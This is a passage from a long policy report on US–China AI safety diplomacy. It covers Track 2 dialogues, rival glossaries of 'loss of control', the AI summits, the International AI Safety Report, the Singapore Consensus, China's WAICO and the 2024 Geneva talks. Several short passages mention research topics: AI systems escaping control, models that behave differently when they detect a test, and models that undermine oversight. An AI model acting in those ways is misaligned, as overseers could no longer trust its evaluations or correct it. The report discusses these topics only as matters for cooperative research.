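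Chris Meserole, one of the American founders, said the organisers feared a military AI arms race between the two countries. They started with two countries because he believed that norms against nuclear proliferation had begun between the superpowers and then spread to others. He now runs the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body set up by Western developers.

For the first few years the teams published nothing. They made time for dinners and side conversations, which Meserole thought helped them stay on good terms when the pandemic moved the meetings online. Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos on chosen topics, and he found the ones about how AI systems fail the most useful. If American officers believe that Chinese engineers do not know how easily a targeting system can misread an image, they will expect China to deploy such systems early and without safeguards, and will feel pressure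 to hurry as well. A memo in which the Chinese team describes the same failure weakens that reason to hurry, though it cannot show that the Chinese military listens to its engineers.

The teams also played through crises. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution wrote many of the scenarios, such as one in which an AI-enabled weapon did something nobody had intended and the players had to prevent escalation. She took care that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident. In later games, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides took turns choosing scenarios, and Schneider found that their choices showed what each side feared.

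### Two definitions of loss of control

The best-known product of the dialogue is a pair of glossaries, in which each side defined terms for itself rather than trying to agree on shared definitions. The Americans first published theirs in August 2024, as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), and Chinese experts wrote their own. Xiao said the teams drew encouragement from the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five recognised nuclear powers published in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussion. In Munich in February 2025, the two sides proposed twenty more terms, and each defined nine of them (Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025)).

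The two entries on loss of control differ in ways that could matter to a negotiator. The Americans define it as a context in which people are unable to direct or oversee an AI system. The Chinese entry, in Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), is by Li Qiang, a specialist in military law. Li considers a system out of control if it does not operate according to the objectives people intended, or if people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. A trading program that pursues the wrong target, but that its owner can switch off at any moment, is therefore out of control under Li's definition but not under the American one.

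Li also lists extremists using a model to learn how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, an example from China's AI Safety Governance Framework. Most American specialists would call this misuse. If the two governments promised to tell each other about every "loss of control", they could in good faith report different events.

Some of the American definitions are also unusual. The glossary's threshold for "existential risk" is permanent harm to 20 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of half the world's infrastructure or livable environment. Many AI researchers use the phrase to mean human extinction or something close to it.

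### Other expert dialogues

Other groups have met for years with less publicity. One met in Thailand in May 2024, while the two governments' delegations were meeting in Geneva. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, was among the Americans, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024). His group had worked on definitions and on a voluntary code of conduct for autonomous weapons before turning to testing standards.

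In one of its exercises, a weapon from "Green-Land" killed a pilot from "Blue-Land" because of a faulty algorithm. The participants quickly saw that neither the United States nor China would believe such an explanation from the other. So they began drafting standards for investigating accidents, which would let a country show that it had found the cause and would keep the weapon out of service until it was repaired. A former American official in the group thought the exercise had persuaded the Chinese participants that general principles were not enough.

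Less is publicly known about Carnegie's dialogues. Scott Singer convenes them, and his published advice gives some idea of his priorities. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) proposes that the two countries compare methods of testing models for extreme risks, including how to organise "red teams", groups of testers who try to make a model misbehave. Singer would not let either side explain the prompts it uses to extract sensitive information, or share specialist biological knowledge.

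Some of these talks cover more than AI safety. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2026) published a consensus document from its dialogue on the digital economy. The document, dated October 2025, also deals with tariffs, export restrictions and TikTok.

In April 2026 three Americans spent six days in Shanghai and Beijing discussing loss of control over AI systems. *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026) describes two conference presentations and a series of private meetings with researchers, officials and people from industry. Kelly, who had served on the National Security Council staff, presented a method for spotting early signs that an AI system is escaping control, adapted from the way intelligence agencies watch for coming crises. The three concluded that there was a basis for structured talks. They do not name the people they met, so readers cannot tell how much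 authority those who encouraged them had.

### Concordia AI as a go-between

Many people in these talks cannot read the other side's publications, and Concordia AI specialises in making them accessible. Soon after the Trump–Xi summit of May 2026, it published *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an English summary of what Chinese scholars were writing. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, one of the scholars it covered, favoured exchanging incident reports and testing methods on equal terms, but said China would not accept a passive role in a risk assessment system that Washington alone had defined. An American official planning to propose joint testing could learn from the summary where the proposal was likely to fail.

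Concordia AI also held a forum at the World AI Conference in July 2026, where Yoshua Bengio and the American scholar Alondra Nelson spoke alongside Xue Lan and Zhou Bowen, the head of Shanghai AI Lab. At the same conference, it launched a new version of its platform for monitoring the risks of frontier models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Concordia AI keeps a database of more than forty Chinese safety evaluations (Concordia AI's *2024 in Review*).

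Western readers who rely on Concordia AI, a small organisation, risk getting a view of the Chinese debate that is shaped by what it chooses to cover. A newsletter about AI safety will naturally quote scholars who write about the subject. Concordia AI does warn readers that the experts' views are not government policy.

### How an idea is supposed to reach a government

Before leaving for Thailand, the Americans discussed their plans with officials from the Pentagon's policy and technology offices and arranged to meet them again afterwards. Much of the reporting back is less formal. One participant told DefenseScoop that former officials "basically debrief over a beer" with old colleagues, and that "you hope the same thing happens on the Chinese side".

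Governments have reason to want such help. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries, in which the people who know most about testing models often have no decision-making power, and those who have it cannot evaluate a frontier model themselves. Diplomats can also use unofficial talks to test wording. Before proposing "meaningful human control", for example, a diplomat can check how Chinese experts understand the phrase.

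At a round of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Kahl raised the danger of criminals and terrorists using AI. His Brookings colleague Kyle Chan built on those remarks in *AI risks from non-state actors*, an essay published early in 2026 that proposes three ways for the American and Chinese governments to cooperate against this threat. The two countries could adopt common safety guidelines, so that a terrorist refused by an American model could not turn to a Chinese one. They could share information about people who had tried to misuse models. They could also open emergency lines, in case a third party attacked one country and made the attack appear to come from the other.

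Qi Haotian, a Chinese member of the dialogue, broadly agreed in a reply published with the essay. Qi wanted the cooperation to begin with small steps, such as parallel safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, and to allow developing countries to benefit from AI.

Shortly before the May summit, Tech Policy Press's *Trump-Xi summit in Beijing should make shared AI risks a priority* endorsed Chan's proposals. According to Brookings, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced after the summit that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices "to make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". In September the governments agreed on the incident channel.

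The timing makes influence possible, but no public document shows that Bessent or anyone in Beijing acted on Chan's essay. The idea was already common. The Oxford Martin initiative had recommended that the two governments discuss how to keep dangerous capabilities from non-state actors, and by May Bessent was warning publicly that AI could help people attack American banks. Bessent's approach also differed from Chan's. Chan started from the fact that anyone can already use powerful models cheaply, and wanted to limit what the models would do for malicious users. Bessent talked about keeping the models themselves out of the wrong hands, which is impossible once a developer has published the weights. The most the record supports is that the dialogue probably helped make the subject familiar to both sides.

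Participants sometimes credit these talks with influencing agreements between leaders. An anonymous member of the Thailand group told DefenseScoop that, without Track 2 talks, AI would probably not have been on the list of results from the leaders' summit of November 2023. Kahl has linked the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue to the leaders' nuclear statement of 2024. They may be right, but both had reason to think well of their own work, and the briefings that could confirm or refute their claims are private.

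### Research that rivals can share

Scientists also cooperate by doing research together, on a larger scale than the dialogues. According to Bucknall and colleagues, American and Chinese researchers write more AI papers together than researchers from any other pair of countries. China has also been the Americans' main foreign partner on safety papers since 2017, though these figures leave out the incomplete data for 2023 and 2024. Because most of the frontier AI dialogues began after the period covered, the figures cannot show whether the dialogues led to more joint work.

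Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of safety research are least dangerous to share with a rival. They assess four areas of research for four dangers: the work might make AI in general more capable, help the rival catch up, reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, or give the rival a chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

| Area | Example | A leading danger |
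|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing power a developer used | Inspectors may see sensitive equipment |
| Protocols | Common rules for reporting AI incidents | A country may shape the rules to favour its own companies |
| Infrastructure | A shared computing cluster for safety research | A partner may use it to build harmful systems |
| Evaluations | Tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks | Techniques that bring out a model's full ability can also improve a rival's model |

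They judge verification and protocols easier to share than infrastructure and evaluations. People who write a protocol mostly put existing knowledge into an agreed form, so they need not reveal anything new. Verification checks a claim that someone has already made, but researchers use evaluations to find out something unknown, and the results can show how to make a model more capable. For example, testers found that telling a model to "think step by step" improved its answers, and developers later built the instruction into some products.

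For example, if the two governments agreed to notify each other of any training run that uses more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a developer might claim that its latest run stayed below that threshold. If the run used 20,000 chips for 45 days (about 3.9 million seconds), and each chip can perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total cannot exceed 20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 3.9 million, or about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector who can confirm the type and number of chips and the dates can therefore accept the claim without seeing the model, its training data or the developer's methods.

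Such a check does not improve anyone's models, and it can be limited to facts that both sides agree to reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let foreign aircraft photograph their territory, but only with approved sensors of a fixed resolution. An inspector walking through a data centre might still notice its security systems, and a device that counts operations inside a chip might require knowledge of the chip's design. A country that helped build the device could also hide a flaw in it and use the flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying outsiders to find such flaws.

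The hardest problem is that the calculation covers only the chips the developer has declared, and the developer could have done the rest of the training in a second data centre. Verifiers would therefore also need to track chips, perhaps through spot checks on shipments. Even from a perfect count, they could not tell whether the finished model deceives its testers or helps people make weapons. The methods are at an early stage, and mathematical proofs that large language models behave safely are much further off.

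Some Chinese participants hold a similar view of verification. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, argues that the two countries should not wait for trust before they cooperate, because Cold War inspections worked without it. Dong, who helped write the Tsinghua glossary, wants scientists from several countries to design the checks jointly. She suspects that American terms such as "safety case" also protect American companies, and jointly designed checks would partly address that concern.

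At a Brookings event on 6 October 2026, however, Matt Sheehan recommended technical exchanges on how to evaluate loss-of-control risks, how to test models that behave differently when they recognise a test, and how to build sealed environments that can contain them, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Bucknall and colleagues had put this area among the harder ones for cooperation, but they compared only the dangers of cooperation, not its benefits. They also accept that rivals could share testing software or work on the reliability of tests at less risk, so the two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. Singer's rule of discussing how to organise tests while keeping the most effective prompts secret seems a sensible limit.

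Others at the event also preferred to start small. James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, thought arms control was not yet a suitable model because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate limits. He considered standards and guidelines more realistic. Chan proposed "selective sharing" of information about incidents, which could start with cases already in the news and later expand. But he also said that the official dialogue mattered a great deal, because people on the Chinese side needed approval from the top.

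## Summits, joint reports and international bodies

Wu Zhaohui, the vice minister who had spoken at the Beijing conference that June, led China's delegation to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. The academics who came with him therefore had the approval from the top that Chan considers necessary on the Chinese side. Summits and international bodies are slow, and their texts are usually vague. But unlike a Track 2 statement, a text signed by a government puts that government on record about AI risk, and other governments can quote it back. The larger meetings also include countries that will use American and Chinese models but not build their own.

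### Bletchley Park

The British government had to defend the invitation at home. Liz Truss, a former prime minister, urged it to withdraw the invitation, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes "fierce opposition" to China's participation. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, argued that any serious AI strategy had to at least try to engage all the leading AI powers. He also hedged by limiting China's role. China joined the first day, but on the second a smaller group of governments, without China, agreed with leading developers on plans for testing new models before release.

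Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether intended or not. They agreed to identify shared risks, build a common scientific understanding of them, develop national policies in response and support an inclusive international network of research on frontier AI safety. The declaration contained no thresholds, inspections or penalties, and it committed governments to far less than the scientists at Ditchley Park had asked for a day earlier.

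Sunak said he invited China because safety rules that bound only Western developers would leave out some of the strongest laboratories. As host, he also had an interest in both AI powers attending. DigiChina describes China's attendance as part of a longer effort to help write the rules. In a 2017 national plan, China had promised to take an active part in governing AI globally, and its Foreign Ministry published the Global AI Governance Initiative days before the summit. Scholars close to the government had also become more interested in catastrophic risk. China may have sent Wu to Bletchley out of ambition, worry about the risks, or both. Signing required very little of his government, so the signature is poor evidence of which motive mattered more.

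### Seoul, Paris and Delhi

The summits' names changed with their subject, from the AI Safety Summit to the AI Seoul Summit, then the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

| Summit | Main text for governments | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Did not sign | Signed |
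| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The hosts of the Seoul summit gave innovation and inclusivity the same priority as safety. The ministers' statement still went further than Bletchley's in one respect, as its signatories agreed to work on thresholds at which a model's risks would become severe. Chinese representatives attended but did not sign the statement. One Chinese company, Zhipu AI, did join the developers' separate safety commitments.

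The positions reversed at the Paris summit, where China signed the closing statement and the United States and Britain refused. China sent Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, who was much more senior than Wu, as Xi Jinping's special envoy. The United States and Britain had nearly opposite reasons for refusing. US Vice President JD Vance attacked European-style regulation of technology, while the British government complained that the statement didn't sufficiently address national security or how global governance would work in practice. Geopolitechs, whose author attended several side events, reports that Vance's speech shocked some of the Chinese participants, who had assumed that Washington and Brussels agreed on AI safety. Many of them felt that the tone had shifted from safety to development. Some expected the safety debate to cool until scientists had stronger evidence that existential dangers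 were imminent or already occurring.

India organised the next summit around "people, planet and progress" and emphasised economic benefits for developing countries. The United States and China both endorsed the declaration, which contained voluntary initiatives but no binding commitments. It was the second summit text that both governments had supported, after the Bletchley Declaration, and both texts required almost nothing specific of them. Negotiators can still cite the Bletchley Declaration, in which both countries accepted that frontier models might cause catastrophe, although later summits added little to that admission.

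### A shared account of the science

The most lasting result of the Bletchley summit may be what is now called the International AI Safety Report. The governments there backed a review of what scientists know about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, and asked Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim edition came out with the Seoul summit, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

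Each participating government nominates an expert to a panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide what the report says. Zeng Yi was China's nominee for the interim edition. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin served as senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was among the writers. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) counts contributors from 30 countries and praises the interim report for being open about uncertainty, including how hard it is to evaluate general-purpose systems thoroughly. It also notes that the report did not impose a single definition of AI safety. That probably made it easier for Chinese experts to take part, since *anquan* has a broad meaning.

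Chatham House compares this work with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports give countries with opposed interests a common set of findings to argue from. Governments approve the climate panel's summaries line by line, so they cannot easily disown them afterwards, but a Chinese nominee who comments on a draft of Bengio's report does not commit Beijing to anything. One advantage of this looser arrangement is that no government can strike out a finding it dislikes.

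Chinese institutions use the report, at least in research. A joint research agenda published in Singapore in 2026, with one writer from Concordia AI, describes itself as a complement to Bengio's report. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo says he thinks the risk classifications coming out of Tsinghua and Zeng's institute in Beijing increasingly resemble the work of the report's community. Zeng had advised on the first edition, so the influence may have run both ways. None of these examples shows a Chinese regulator using the report, which would be stronger evidence of uptake.

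### Outside the network of institutes

Britain and the United States launched their AI safety institutes at Bletchley, and in Seoul a group of governments that did not include China agreed to link such institutes in a network. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Individual Chinese experts joined some of the San Francisco sessions.

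Nobody has established why China stayed out of the network. DigiChina lists guesses made at the time: Chinese ministries may have been slow to agree on an institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited. According to Geopolitechs, the Chinese delegation saw the network as an American attempt to standardise model testing within the West, and in effect a regulatory system that excluded China. If foreign buyers began to require the network's tests, Chinese developers would have to pass tests that no Chinese body had helped design.

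China presented CnAISDA in Paris in February 2025, partly to give foreign institutes a counterpart. That removed one practical objection to China's membership, but another remained because CnAISDA is a loose association of institutions and had no secretariat at its launch. A foreign institute that wanted a joint test could not tell who could agree to it.

By July 2026, Triolo saw more capable and more specialised organisations. Shanghai AI Lab was building the tools for evaluating models, while institutes in Beijing worked on which risks to evaluate. He described this as a parallel architecture to the Western one. He also found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Lab could legally demand Alibaba's or DeepSeek's models before release. A foreign partner could therefore compare methods with the lab but not count on it to bring an unreleased Chinese model to a joint test.

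### The Singapore Consensus

Staff from several of the network's members meet their Chinese counterparts in Singapore. The Singaporean government brought together scientists, developers and officials in April 2025, and again on 18 and 19 May 2026, to agree on which research would do most to make AI safe. Each meeting led to a document called the Singapore Consensus.

A steering committee of fourteen oversaw the second edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026). Five of its members work at Chinese institutions: Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Lab and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. Casper and Mindermann led the writing with Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. They took part as individuals, as the IDAIS scientists do, but came from a much wider range of employers.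 They include staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group, as well as people from the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, the EU's AI Office and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The contributors include no one from DeepSeek or the American government.

The first edition sorted research into three areas. Risk assessment comes first because its results inform decisions about building and releasing a system. The second area covers methods for developing a system that does what its designers specify, and the third covers methods for monitoring a system in use and intervening when it goes wrong. The 2026 edition added a fourth area, societal resilience, on the grounds that prevention was visibly failing. Casper and Mindermann point to growing numbers of cyberattacks and sexual-abuse images made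 with AI, and to models with published weights that trail the best closed models by an estimated 3 to 12 months. The contributors therefore want faster software repairs and screening of synthetic DNA orders, as the London scientists did that April.

The new edition also directly addresses loss of control. It describes models that undermine oversight as a major practical problem for safety testing, and notes that leading developers increasingly use AI to supervise AI, so their staff may struggle to check the supervision. It calls for evaluations that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. Chinese company staff and researchers at state institutions contributed to this text. Their contribution is better evidence of shared concern than a summit declaration, because the text's technical language leaves little room for different interpretations.

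The organisers won so much agreement partly because they asked for little. The document sets research priorities, not policy, and cites Bucknall and colleagues on how much of that research rivals can safely share. It also lists many priorities, from prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent) to chatbots that reinforce a vulnerable user's delusions. A contributor who cared about only one of them had no reason to object to the others. Contributors did not have to say what a company should give up or which research should lose funding. Casper and Mindermann concede that better methods alone will not be enough, since developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods.

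### Shanghai as a diplomatic venue

China attended these meetings as a guest while turning its own trade fair, the World AI Conference (WAIC), into a summit. WAIC began in 2018 as part of Shanghai's plan to become a centre of the AI industry. According to Thome (2026), in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, China now uses it to pursue its foreign policy on AI. The 2024 conference issued a Shanghai Declaration covering AI development, safety and governance. Premier Li Qiang spoke in 2024 and 2025, and Xi gave the opening address in 2026. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended that year.

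The 2025 conference produced the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which contains 13 proposals. Those on safety call for shared platforms on which countries would recognise one another's safety tests, a global framework for sharing information about threats, more research on how models work internally, and safety guidelines for open-source developers. Mutual recognition would mean a model tested in Shanghai would not have to repeat the same test in Singapore or London. China was asking at its own conference for roughly what the institute network might have given it. But Concordia AI pointed out that the plan was issued in the conference's name, not the central government's, and that no agency had public responsibility for carrying it out. More than 30 countries and organisations took part in a ministerial meeting held alongside the conference, and the official account of it focused mostly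 on closing the gap between rich and poor countries in AI.

Smaller meetings in the same week often matter more for dialogue with the West. In 2025 Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment, two Tsinghua centres and two groups from Oxford held a closed workshop on early warning and crisis coordination. Xi's presence a year later gave the safety discussions more weight. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Forum* that his speech contained his first known reference to loss of control as a risk of AI in particular. She doubts that it shows worry about alignment as Western researchers use the word. In the same collection, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group suggests another reason for the reference, which is that Chinese models are now close to the frontier and a government that wants to lead has to engage with other countries' fears.

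Fewer prominent Americans now attend the Shanghai conference. Thome lists Elon Musk, Henry Kissinger and the former Google chief Eric Schmidt among the speakers of earlier years, and finds that none of the well-known Western technologists and former officials from those years attended in 2026. Western scientists still came, including Bengio, who spoke at Concordia AI's forum, and the organisers counted 432 foreign speakers. But the conference had become less useful for meeting American business or political leaders.

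### China's cooperation organisation

Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) at the 2025 conference but gave few details. On 16 July 2026, the day before the next conference opened, 29 countries signed an agreement to found it. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) names Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among them. Others signed within weeks. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members, including Brazil, South Africa, Malaysia, Vietnam and Iran, and the Chinese government soon put the number at 38. No member of the G7 or the European Union has joined.

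Anna Sytnik, a Russian adviser on the BRICS group of emerging economies, describes the agreement's terms in an opinion article, *Интеллектуальное большинство*. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. Each member has one vote in its council, which decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority. If all 38 signatories ratified and voted, 26 could carry a disputed decision. China would have only one vote, but the secretariat will be in Shanghai, and whoever prepares the council's papers has influence beyond voting. The agreement does not limit the share of the budget that a single donor may provide. It also does not create a permanent independent body of scientists, although the organisation intends to help align technical standards.

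Mitigating risk is among the organisation's aims, but according to SESEC its first priority is to train people and widen access to AI in developing countries, followed by matching technology suppliers with countries that want the technology. Its lack of scientific staff is the omission that matters most for safety, because it would have to take its safety tests from elsewhere, and Chinese institutions are the obvious source. A government that adopts those tests along with Chinese models might check carefully for some dangers and hardly at all for others.

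Observers disagree about how far the organisation competes with Western-led bodies. In DigiChina's collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls it a deliberate counterweight to them, but will not believe it has real traction until a broader range of countries joins. The Business Times' *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club* warns against dismissing it as theatre, because it could shape how countries use AI even if it has no formal authority. In Graylin and colleagues, Alvin Wang Graylin thinks China does intend a rival institution, but that the training and computing power it offers closely match what the UN wants to provide. He recommends that Western governments seek observer status and take part in its technical work on evaluation.

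Kazakhstan belongs both to the new organisation and to Pax Silica, an American-led technology alliance. Sytnik reports that Washington has drafted a warning that countries in a competing Chinese system could lose their place in the American one. Singapore, which is also in Pax Silica, was still considering China's invitation to join the new organisation. If the warning became policy, it would put pressure on the countries best placed to bring the two sides together.

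The organisation is not yet fully in operation. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, a Foreign Ministry spokesman said that China was the first country to ratify it and that preparations to set up the organisation were continuing, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). Members have already met in Beijing. At what Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* calls the first summit, Iran's delegates proposed a department for AI ethics and condemned American and Israeli military use of AI. The agreement leaves military use of AI outside the organisation's work.

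### The United Nations

China describes its organisation as supporting the UN, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, has treated it that way. He spoke at the Shanghai conference and called the new body a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. The UN also has two AI bodies of its own, a scientific panel and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. China had urged their early launch in its action plan a month earlier.

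The 40 members of the UN's AI panel serve for three years and publish an annual assessment of the opportunities, risks and effects of AI. Their appointment in February 2026 would normally have been a formality, but the United States asked for a recorded vote and lost by 117 to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. Only Paraguay joined it in voting against. China and Russia voted in favour, as did America's allies in Europe and Asia. The American representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate", the Associated Press reported in a story carried by Newsday. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had taken a similar position at the Security Council in September 2025, when he rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert central control over AI.

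Supporting the UN also serves Beijing's interests. Most UN members are developing countries. Many of them want cheap access to AI, and Chinese companies offer capable models that anyone can download. At the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, China's ambassador spoke on "bridging AI divides", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. All 193 member states could attend, and 163 sent delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). The co-chairs' summary highlights the same divides, infrastructure and skills, human rights, and the protection of children.

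More than 1,500 written submissions had come in beforehand. Graylin and colleagues report that most of the non-governmental groups ranked safety first, while governments prioritized building their own capacity. A forum that answers to governments will therefore tend to spend its time on access to AI, even though many of the people who write to it are more worried about the dangers.

Graylin did find one possible role for the UN in AI safety. Several people he met in Shanghai, without being asked, supported an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and perhaps linked to the UN. The standard would cover the strongest models only if the United States accepted it, and in February the United States had voted against a panel whose only role is to write reports.

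## The first government talks, 2023 to 2025

Two weeks after the Bletchley summit, on 15 November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) gave the purpose of the talks as addressing the risks of advanced AI systems and improving AI safety. The short Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), did not mention the risks.

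The US government had hoped for more from the summit. Press reports beforehand predicted a joint pledge to keep AI out of nuclear command, but according to Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, the two sides did not even set up formal discussions on the subject. They left it to Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, China's top diplomat. The general talks on AI took another six months to arrange. Martina and Hunnicutt reported in *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* that Wang and the American secretary of state, Antony Blinken, agreed in Beijing in April 2024 to hold the first meeting.

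### Geneva, May 2024

The delegations met on 14 May. The table draws on the White House's summary, *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), and the Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary, which Geopolitechs translated.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Tarun Chhabra, National Security Council; Seth Center, State Department | Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
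| Others present | Commerce Department | Ministries for science and for industry, the economic planning agency, the Cyberspace Administration, the Party's foreign affairs office |
| On global rules | Build a "global consensus" on safe and trustworthy AI | Give the United Nations the leading role |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |

Before the talks, American officials told reporters that they had ruled out joint research and that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation", according to Nextgov's *US, China to meet on AI risks* (2024). Those policies included the export rules that kept Nvidia's advanced chips out of China. Washington had revised these rules several times in the previous 18 months. The officials wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of advanced systems and expected no specific results.

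China's published agenda was looser. It listed the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The last item allowed either side to raise almost anything, and China raised the export rules.

In their summaries, both governments described the tone of the meeting politely, but each also made a harsher complaint without giving details. Geopolitechs thought the American charge of misuse probably referred to surveillance, disinformation and human rights. According to the Chinese summary, both sides saw opportunities and risks in AI, but neither government named a danger that the two had agreed to work on.

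Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned the conversation to export controls. In a radio interview, WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), Center said the Chinese officials were professional and courteous, but he thought they had decided to "play for geopolitical advantage". Sullivan conceded in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the meeting produced no significant results. He said the two sides had identified critical areas of risk that needed more work, but he did not list them.

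### Why the two sides talked past each other

The usual explanation, that the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent diplomats, is roughly right, as is Singer's addition that the diplomats wanted the export controls eased. But the Chinese delegation also included officials from the ministries that fund AI research and regulate the industry, and a State Department official co-led the American one. The more important difference was who ran each delegation.

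Beijing assigned the talks to the Foreign Ministry's department for North America, although its arms control department handles negotiations on global AI governance. Geopolitechs inferred that China saw the meeting mainly as part of its relations with the United States, with AI safety second. An official responsible for those relations has grievances to raise at every meeting, and in 2024 chips were among the main ones. Chhabra and Center, who worked on technology and national security, had come to discuss what advanced models might do.

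The Americans then raised the subject on which Chinese officials trusted them least. Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese "naturally view" any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". In 2024 they had a particular reason to, because US export controls already limited the computing power that Chinese developers could buy. If an American official had proposed that both countries delay models that failed a safety test, a Chinese diplomat could have taken it as a second restriction on the same companies. The natural reply would have been to ask about the export controls, which the American delegation had no authority to discuss. According to Singer, Washington rejected easing the controls in return for safety commitments.

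The two sides also disagreed about who was behind on safety. Geopolitechs, whose author had taken part in several expert discussions in the preceding months, reported that American experts mostly wanted to know whether China took catastrophic risks seriously. Many Chinese experts thought their country was already ahead in regulating AI, because its companies had to label AI-generated content, use lawful training data and pass safety assessments. The United States relied on voluntary promises and an executive order that the next president could cancel, as Donald Trump did on his first day back in office. The Chinese rules had little to do with the catastrophic risks that concerned the Americans, so each side could sincerely believe that the other was less careful.

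It is still unclear whether the Chinese delegates dismissed loss of control because they doubted the risk or as a negotiating tactic. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm, only six months earlier. Center suspected a tactic. But he also told WVIA that more Chinese researchers now take the risks seriously and that China's leaders speak more openly about safety, which suggests that some of the doubt in 2024 was real. The reason matters for later talks because evidence can persuade delegates who doubt the risk, but not those who are holding out for chips.

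### Why no second round followed

Officials had described the Geneva meeting as the first of several, according to *Will Trump and Xi try to slow the AI arms race?*, a New York Times report reprinted by News Times. Geopolitechs also expected another meeting, since both governments had said they wanted to keep talking. Neither government seems to have formally ended the series.

The Americans had little reason to resume the talks quickly. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, some complained privately that the Chinese team had not seriously engaged with the risks of frontier AI. A US presidential election was also less than six months away. In the week after the Geneva talks, a commentary from RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that a Trump administration might suspend the dialogue.

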